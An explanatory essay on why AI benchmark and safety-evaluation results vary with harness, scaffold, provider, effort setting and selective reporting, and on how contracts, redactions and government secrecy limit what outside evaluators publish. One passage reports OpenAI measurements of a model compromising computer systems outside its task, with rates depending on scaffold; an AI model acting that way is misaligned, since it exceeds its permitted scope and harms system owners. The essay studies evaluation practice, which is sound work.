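METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how it counted the suspicious runs. Every tester makes choices like this, but few publish the results that other choices would have produced.

To make a score comparable, a tester should choose the following before the first run and publish them with the result: the exact model version, the provider that serves it, the prompt, the number of attempts per item, the tools, the effort setting, the budget, the scorer and its version, and the harness and its version. Each can change a score by more than the usual gap between two leading models.

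### How LLaMA 65B got two scores on MMLU

In 2023, people noticed that LLaMA 65B's MMLU score was much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face investigated by running three programs on the same multiple-choice questions, according to its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

The benchmark's original code compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM has the model write an answer and accepts only the right letter. An earlier version of EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four answers, each with its letter and text.

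| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower with the harness than with the other two programs, which put it behind Falcon 40B. GPT-NeoX scored higher with the harness than with the other two, where it was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The prompts also differed slightly, since the harness left out a line naming the subject. Hugging Face didn't test the prompt and the scoring rule separately, so it's not certain how much each contributed to the differences in scores.

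Volunteers then changed EleutherAI's harness to follow the original method. If a report names the harness but not its version, readers therefore can't tell which of two very different tests was used.

### The software around an agent

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that controls what input the model gets at each step, runs its tool calls, and determines when to retry or stop. Many people call the scaffold a harness, which is confusing because evaluation frameworks are also called harnesses.

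Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected cases where the model stayed the same and the scaffold changed. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models of similar ability. Limiting the claim to similar models makes it easier to satisfy, and the collected cases may overstate the effect because people are more likely to publish large effects than small ones. Still, a 2-point lead means very little if the two models ran in different scaffolds.

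The best scaffold may differ between models. In results that Batzner and colleagues gathered for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code and 42.2% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% against 42.2% in Claude Code. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so the difference is 16 tasks for Opus 4.5 and four for Opus 4.1, and the four-task difference could be luck.

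Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. A tester can run every model in one fixed scaffold, which gives a fair ranking for that scaffold only. Or the tester can run every model in several scaffolds and publish all the results, including how often the ranking changes. The second design is more informative but multiplies the cost.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, using 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. On their scale, 0 means that a ranking is all noise and 1 means that it would repeat perfectly. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model in a particular scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves scored only 0.15 to 0.84. For *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

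V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/*t* + V(model × scaffold)/*s* + V(rest)/(*ts*)]

Here V(model) is the variance in models' general ability. V(model × task) and V(model × scaffold) measure how far particular tasks or scaffolds suit some models better than others, and V(rest) is the remaining noise. Suppose these are 1, 2, 1 and 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because they don't shrink the scaffold term. Keeping 50 tasks and adding two scaffolds would raise it to 0.77. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues found that unlimited tasks would add at most 0.097 to reliability. Many of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of their scaffold effects are rough.

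It helps to run the same configuration twice before measuring the effect of a scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment on 15 tasks from *τ*-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Changing one scaffold setting lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks, on an exact rerun. Fifteen tasks are too few to separate a scaffold effect of this size from noise.

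Scaffolds can also affect safety results, sometimes drastically. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems outside its task. The rate with the product's scaffold and system prompt could be less than a hundredth of the rate in the research set-up. This result comes from one evaluation by the developer and may not hold for others. A safety report should still specify whether the tester used the product's set-up, a research set-up or both.

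### Provider, effort and attempts

Several companies may serve the same open-weight model under the same name. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B. The fastest produced text 12 times as quickly as the slowest, and accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. That is a gap of 9.5 points, but the paper also gives it as 12.5, so the exact size is doubtful. The paper attributes the gap to some services running the model at lower numerical precision.

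Running the model locally doesn't remove the problem, because inference engines (the programs that run a model) differ too. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on GSM8K with the popular engine Ollama than with the reference engine. Changing the engine didn't change the order of the models in 19 of 20 comparisons, but their scores were often far apart. The choice of engine matters more when models have similar scores.

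*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) separates the causes of variation between engines. The engine itself produces a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, which rises to 4.4 points when sampling noise and each engine's default settings are included. A tester can eliminate the part of the total variance that comes from the defaults, about 40%, by setting every value explicitly.

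Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, have become one of the largest influences on a score. Artificial Analysis published these results with its October 2026 Intelligence Index:

| Model | Effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
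| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 35 | $0.98 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index at maximum effort, but at low effort it scores a point below the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum. For someone who can spend only $1.30 per task, GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort is clearly a better choice than Opus 5.5 at low effort. Going from low to maximum effort adds 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a tester who leaves every model on its default setting isn't treating them equally.

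A budget can have a similar effect, as the $2 limit did for GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Testers should publish any limit on money, time or tokens, and how many answers reached it.

The number of attempts means little without the rule for combining them. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each item on any one attempt and gets five attempts. Its score is 50% if the tester averages the attempts, 97% if one success is enough, and 3% if all five must succeed. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, Artificial Analysis runs each task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and uses pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt. The repeats make this score steadier without raising it.

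### Every Eval Ever, block by block

Every Eval Ever is the shared format that Batzner and colleagues designed for recording all this. Each evaluation run gets one file in JSON, a structured text format, with the information in five blocks:

| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, whether it comes from a new run or a published document, and how the tester is related to the developer |
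| Model | The model's identifier, and the online provider or local engine that ran it |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature, token limits and stop sequences, plus tools and sandbox for agents |
| Results | Each score, its possible range, whether higher or lower is better, and its uncertainty |
| Individual items | An optional second file with prompts, answers, reference answers, marks and tool calls |

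The results block matters because one name can cover several measures. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on one standard text is 5.47 when averaged over tokens and 8.79 when averaged over words. The predictions are identical, but a reader comparing the two figures might think the higher one came from a damaged model.

Converters turn logs from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect into the shared format, so testers don't have to fill it in by hand. Contributors have added other converters for public leaderboards. A tester can then check the converted file with a command-line tool and submit it to the shared store on Hugging Face.

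Maintainers correct an accepted record by adding a new one linked to it, rather than overwriting it, so earlier analyses remain repeatable. They also keep conflicting results. For example, both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores are valid records, and the entry for the harness explains why they differ.

The format accepts incomplete records because a stricter one would exclude most existing results. As a result, the store is large but has many gaps. About 71% of its records come from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, and 98% of all records don't identify the provider that served the model. If an item has no numeric mark in the log, the converter for EleutherAI's harness gives it zero and records the answer as wrong. Anyone reusing those files should look for missing marks before calculating an average.

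Batzner and colleagues used the format to check how well old results could be reproduced. They reran three older open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each score with the official one. Most scores matched, but three problems stood out.

On a test of whether two product listings describe the same item, both runs had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but none of the questions matched. A newer version of a common data-handling library had ordered the rows differently, so the same random seed picked different items. On a reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were all blank because Pythia had begun each one with a line break. HELM treated the line break as the signal to stop, so it deleted the whole answer and scored it zero.

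On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the marks agreed only about 92% of the time. The recipe uses a temperature of 1.0, so the answers vary from run to run. If a model has a chance *p* of getting a mark, two independent runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Even when *p* is 4%, this is only about 92%, so random variation alone could explain the disagreement.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating everything in the store would cost about $4,000 with a very cheap model and no model-based grading, $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one. They assume short questions and answers and leave out agents, so the real cost would be much higher. Their mid-priced estimate works out to 96 cents per result, while a single run of Claude Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench Hard cost $412.

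### Describing the test itself

Croissant Tasks and Eval Factsheets cover how a test is supposed to work, which Every Eval Ever mostly leaves out. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) separates the problem from the solution. The benchmark's author publishes a machine-readable file that specifies the data, the form of the answers and the metrics. Each tester adds a file with a model and its results.

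The researchers had an AI agent rebuild five published evaluations from such files, with up to three hints from a person. It implemented 97.1% of the metrics correctly from the files and 90% from the papers. The whole difference came from one benchmark on brain scans, so the experiment shows that the files can be enough to rebuild an evaluation but is only weak evidence that they work better than a paper.

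*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a questionnaire for human readers. The 27 questions cover who made the evaluation, what it measures, how it is built, how it works and how reliable it is. The paper's example for HumanEval includes a warning that prompt format changes scores by about 10%. A benchmark needs only one factsheet, which every report of a run can link to.

### Sharing the run logs

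The blank answers would have made Pythia look like a weak model in a table of averages. Batzner and colleagues could find the cause because HELM had published the individual answers.

Testers have to protect private test items, since a full evaluation log contains the questions and often the answers. They can publish complete logs for the public items and only the scores for the private ones. They should identify the private items by arbitrary numbers, because Every Eval Ever uses a hash of the question and its reference answer, which could reveal a short answer to someone who has the question. An agent's log may also contain passwords or access keys, so testers should check for these before publishing it.

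### The best of 27 variants

Even if a tester runs everything correctly and records every setting, a published score can still be misleading if it is the best of many versions and the rest go unreported. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this problem on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of the votes between them.

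Singh and colleagues found that developers could test many unreleased variants on the site and didn't have to publish all the scores. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome.

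As an experiment, they also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error. Each variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or nearly half. Picking the highest of the 27 ratings gives a score that is, on average, 2.0 standard errors too high. The average excess is 1.5 standard errors for the best of ten and about 2.25 for the best of 50, so most of the gain comes from the first few variants. The identical copies had standard errors of about 11 points, so with errors that size the best of 27 would gain about 22 points by luck alone.

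LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible. A gain of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible because these ratings are based on more votes. LMArena adds that the gain fades as new votes arrive. If a model collects another 3,000 votes after its release, the average error from the selection should halve.

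LMArena's criticism of the paper's simulation is fair. The size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and the paper gives both 100 points for ten variants and 50 points for 20. LMArena is also right that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than chance would explain. But picking the best of several scores takes advantage of chance differences, so this doesn't answer the paper's objection.

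The operators also argue that the site helps developers find their best model. This is partly true, since variants usually differ in quality. If the variants' true abilities vary as much as the errors in their scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant is luck. The developer can reasonably release that variant, but should expect its next score to be lower.

On fairness, LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many variants as the site can handle. Small labs may not have known this, or may not have had many variants to submit. LMArena promised to state the policy more clearly. It also promised to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that an earlier LMArena reply on social media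 didn't address the cherry-picking. He also pointed out that the unpublished scores would help people judge how well each company was doing. Publishing all of them, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would be a better remedy than a temporary label.

A tester who tries several prompts, scaffolds or effort settings and reports the highest score can inflate the result on any benchmark. The gain is usually smaller than two standard errors, because all the configurations face the same questions and their chance errors are partly correlated. It's best to choose the settings on separate questions, run the scored test once and publish the number of configurations tried.

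### A sample report

The pharmacists from the earlier sections could publish their result like this. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Entry | Sample report | What a reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy on questions about medicine labels, without tools | Whether the headline claims more than this |
| Model | Example-1, version 2026-11-12, as returned by the API | Whether the name could refer to several versions |
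| Provider and date | The developer's own API, 1–2 December 2026 | Whether the provider had faults or made changes at that time |
| Items | 320 public and 200 private questions, dataset version 1.2 | Whether an older score used a different edition |
| Prompt | One instruction plus the question, with the full text in the repository | Whether other models received the same prompt |
| Attempts | One per question, with three repeated after server errors | Whether wrong answers got a second chance |
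| Tools | None, and no web access | Whether the model could have looked up the answers |
| Effort | High, on a scale from low to maximum | What a rival's setting was and what it cost |
| Budget | 16,000 tokens per answer, $31 in total | How many answers reached the limit (here two, marked wrong) |
| Harness | Inspect, with its version and the task code fixed in the repository | Whether someone else could run the same code |
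| Scorer | A fixed version of another developer's model, with its instructions published | How often it agrees with people (here on 97 of 100 answers) |
| Score | 80.0% ± 4.4 points on public questions, 74.5% ± 6.0 on private ones | Whether a claimed lead is larger than the margin of error |
| Unusual results | Four refusals marked wrong, no missing answers | Whether refusals or crashes explain a low score |
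| Configurations tried | Three prompts on 50 separate questions, then one scored run | Whether the score is the best of many |
| Logs | Complete for public questions, marks only for private ones | Whether a few wrong answers really are wrong |

The public and private scores differ by 5.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the difference is not clear evidence of contamination.

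Suppose the developer of a rival model announces 84% on the 320 public questions. If the developer ran it with web search and at maximum effort, the 4-point lead is weak evidence that the rival would answer questions about medicine labels better under the same settings. If all the settings match, the lead is still within the margin of error for two separate scores, which is about 6 points. With both sets of logs, a reader could compare the models question by question and might find that the lead is real. If the developer hasn't published the effort setting, the tools or the number of configurations tried, the pharmacists can test the rival themselves for roughly the price of the first test.

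## Publishing what an outside test found

The pharmacists can publish their scores without asking permission, because they tested a public model at their own expense. An organisation that tests an unreleased model has usually signed a contract first. The contract may let the developer read the report before publication, remove parts of it or block it, and readers need to know which of these it allows.

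### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors on 19 November 2025, the day METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

The first excerpt lets assessors use their results for research, academic publication and education, provided the use is non-commercial and doesn't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. Assessors must also submit their work "for review and approval in writing" before they publish or disclose it. The excerpt doesn't set a deadline for OpenAI to respond or limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse.

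OpenAI's confidential information includes its "Non-Public Models and outputs thereof", along with anything an assessor discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the proposed publication date, and the definition covers individual versions and snapshots. If an assessor tests an early checkpoint, the final model and a helpful-only version, and OpenAI releases only the final model, the results from the other two stay confidential, even though outsiders can't test those versions themselves.

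The second excerpt defines confidential information even more broadly, to include what the assessor learns about OpenAI's business, all the work the assessor produces under the contract, and the terms of the contract. An assessor might therefore need permission just to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. OpenAI eased that problem by publishing the excerpts, because the definition excludes information that is already public through no fault of the assessor. It also excludes material the assessor already had, which should protect test questions written before the contract.

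The third excerpt lists exceptions and seems to come from a different agreement, since it refers to a "Researcher" rather than a "Supplier". Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times. A more useful exception covers results in a noncommercial research paper if they come from the public version of a model. A researcher with this agreement could apparently repeat a test on launch day and publish the new results. Under the first excerpt, publishing work done for OpenAI requires approval even after the launch. An evaluator negotiating a contract should ask for the third excerpt's wording.

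OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that non-disclosure agreements let it share information that assessors need. These are sensible reasons. Tests before a launch are rushed, for example, and an evaluator may not know about a bug in the checkpoint. But they don't justify a veto, because a company can correct errors by commenting on a draft and protect secrets by removing particular passages. A company that can do both needs a veto only to block accurate reports that reveal no secrets.

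A veto weakens independence even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose ten organisations test a company's models and three find serious problems. If the company blocks two of those three reports, readers see serious problems in one of eight reports (12.5%) instead of three of ten (30%). There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this. It points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after its review, but these don't show whether it blocked others. A veto can also affect reports without being used, because an evaluator who expects a refusal may soften the draft beforehand.

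In 2026, four large developers, including OpenAI, gave METR a good deal of access without having a veto, though some developers might share less on those terms.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May, assessed risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

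The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. The accuracy check that OpenAI wants therefore worked without giving the companies a veto.

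METR acknowledges that a company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. This gave each company a partial veto. A company that disliked its private report couldn't have stopped METR from writing about the others, but it could have withdrawn without readers knowing it had ever taken part, so they can't tell whether there was a fifth company.

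Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report.

The last limit, METR's dependence on good relations with the companies, is harder to fix with a contract. METR says this dependence affected how it designed the pilot and how readily it contested redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak, irrelevant claims is good editing, but METR had a reason to judge unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones, and readers can't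 see where it drew the line. A reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator, which seems right as long as testing is voluntary.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its record partly supports this. In May 2026, it published a review of an Anthropic risk report and said it didn't think the report adequately supported its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had relied on.

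### When the evaluator sees more than it can publish

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

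METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction summary. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching those conclusions. A table lists important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

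Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since speeding up every developer could make the risks worse. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart without seeing the redacted text.

The redactions matter more here than they would if the evidence were a score above or below an agreed limit, where readers could reasonably take METR's word for the result. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on a question where well-informed people could disagree.

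Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned of this about six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" AI companies' safety. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers can't develop standards for verification if they have to rely on other people's opaque judgments.

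A redacted report is still very different from a blocked one. Because METR could describe the gaps, readers know how much weight to put on the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is more reassuring about redactions, stating that it describes every one that was important to its conclusions. It also includes a finding unfavorable to Anthropic, that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

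Confidentiality also leaves fewer people inside the evaluator who can spot a mistake before a report is published. Under a policy that METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model's abilities, the test dates or even which developer they are working with, and they use a codename for it. This is a good way to prevent leaks, and it gives developers less reason to demand control over publication.

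### What the US testing centre publishes

Governments have their own agreements with developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover targeted research and tests before and after a model's release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

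On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's summary of the story named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. On 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd agreed that the government had to protect national security but argued that open findings help other researchers. The centre had, for example, used its published tests to warn businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

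The reported order either didn't cover everything or didn't last. On 23 July the centre published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute. NIST also lists assessments of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, and of GLM-5.3, released in August.

All three models are Chinese. The only test of an unreleased model on NIST's list is a joint one with the UK from before June 2025, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. So the centre apparently wasn't publishing separate reports on unreleased American models anyway, and the order may have changed less than it seemed to. A published government test would tell other researchers the most about an unreleased American model, because they can't check the results themselves as they can for Z.ai's models, which have open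 weights.

The centre has since changed its name again, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Older documents still use CAISI.

Its mandate now refers to SI rather than AI, because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's current mandate for the centre lists six tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers and "unclassified evaluations" of risks to national security, but not publishing the results of those evaluations. The centre still publishes guidance, and it is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves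 what a person can do.

### The undisclosed federal testing framework

The word "unclassified" in that mandate matters because there is now also a classified process. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) determines when a model is advanced enough to be covered.

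The order also calls for a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. Budd points out that the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. A developer might therefore submit a model without learning in detail how it performed.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records four days later and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government hasn't disclosed which companies take part or what legal authority the framework rests on, and Allen argues that the executive branch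 is now choosing which companies can release their products. That claim goes further than the public evidence, since the order makes the reviews voluntary, but outsiders can't check how voluntary they are in practice without the framework's text.

In mid-September the government released 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus found nearly everything of interest blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). About all he could learn was that Kratsios and another senior technology official had taken part in the discussions. Some people described the documents as a partial release of the framework, which overstates how much the government disclosed.

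Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework and the documents naming the government's "trusted partners". On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and notes that it came despite a September agreement with the group.

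The government cited three exemptions for the seven-page document, covering classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents such as drafts and legal advice. The third fits a finished policy poorly, but a court could uphold the secrecy on the first alone.

Keeping the test items secret makes sense, since a published hacking test could help attackers. It is less clear why the rules for taking part, or the consequences of a bad result, should be secret too. Until the government publishes these, readers can learn almost nothing about a model's safety from a developer's statement that it went through the federal review.

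### The case for selective disclosure

The United States belongs to a ten-member international network of public AI institutes that recommends something quite different. The network also includes Canada, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and met in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper by the Canadian institute on what evaluators should share.

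The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, with "selective disclosure" for dangerous details. It says evaluators should clearly state what a test was for and how they ran it, so that others can judge the result and compare it with their own. They should withhold material such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons, hacking tasks and methods of getting around a model's safeguards, because publishing it could enable misuse or contaminate future tests.

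A report on a virology test, for example, could give the number of questions, the experts' scores, the model version, which safeguards were on and the margin of error. It could leave out the questions, the answers and any prompt that defeated the safeguards. Readers couldn't verify the answer key, but a confidential outside check, like the one suggested for the pharmacists' private questions, could partly make up for that.

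How far readers can trust a redacted report depends on who chose the redactions. A developer has much more to gain from removing an embarrassing result than an evaluator has from leaving out a dangerous prompt, yet both can describe what they removed as sensitive. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could propose redactions, and someone with no stake in the result could read the full report and rule on them. This would take time, and the developer would have to trust one more person with its secrets, but the ruling would be much better evidence that the redactions are justified than the developer's own assurance.

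### Four statements to look for

Readers can't see the contract behind an external report, so they have to rely on what the evaluator says about it. The statements to look for concern access, payment, approval and redactions:

| Statement | What it should tell the reader | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model versions, which safeguards were on, the dates, and any internal information the developer supplied | The report says only that the evaluator had "early access" |
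| Payment | Any money, credits or free use of models, and whether payment depended on the result | The report mentions fees but not free credits |
| Approval | Who read the draft, how long before publication, and whether they could block it | The report thanks the developer for its "review" without explaining what that meant |
| Redactions | Who removed information, for what reason, and whether the conclusions depend on it | The report gives a confident conclusion with little evidence and no redaction statement |

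The payment statement should also cover support from sources other than the company under test. METR can't accept donations even from employees of frontier developers, but it gets free model access from the companies it assesses and money from the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, which it advises on risk. This support doesn't discredit METR's work, and readers can take it into account because METR discloses it.

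If a developer's system card summarizes an outside test, readers should look for the evaluator's full report. If there isn't one, they can ask the evaluator whether it was free to publish one. If the evaluator refuses to answer, that may simply mean its contract is confidential, which is also useful to know.

For a test of a public model, the statements can be short. The pharmacists could write: "We paid the developer's usual price for access. No developer saw this report before publication. We withheld only the private questions and the logs that contain them."
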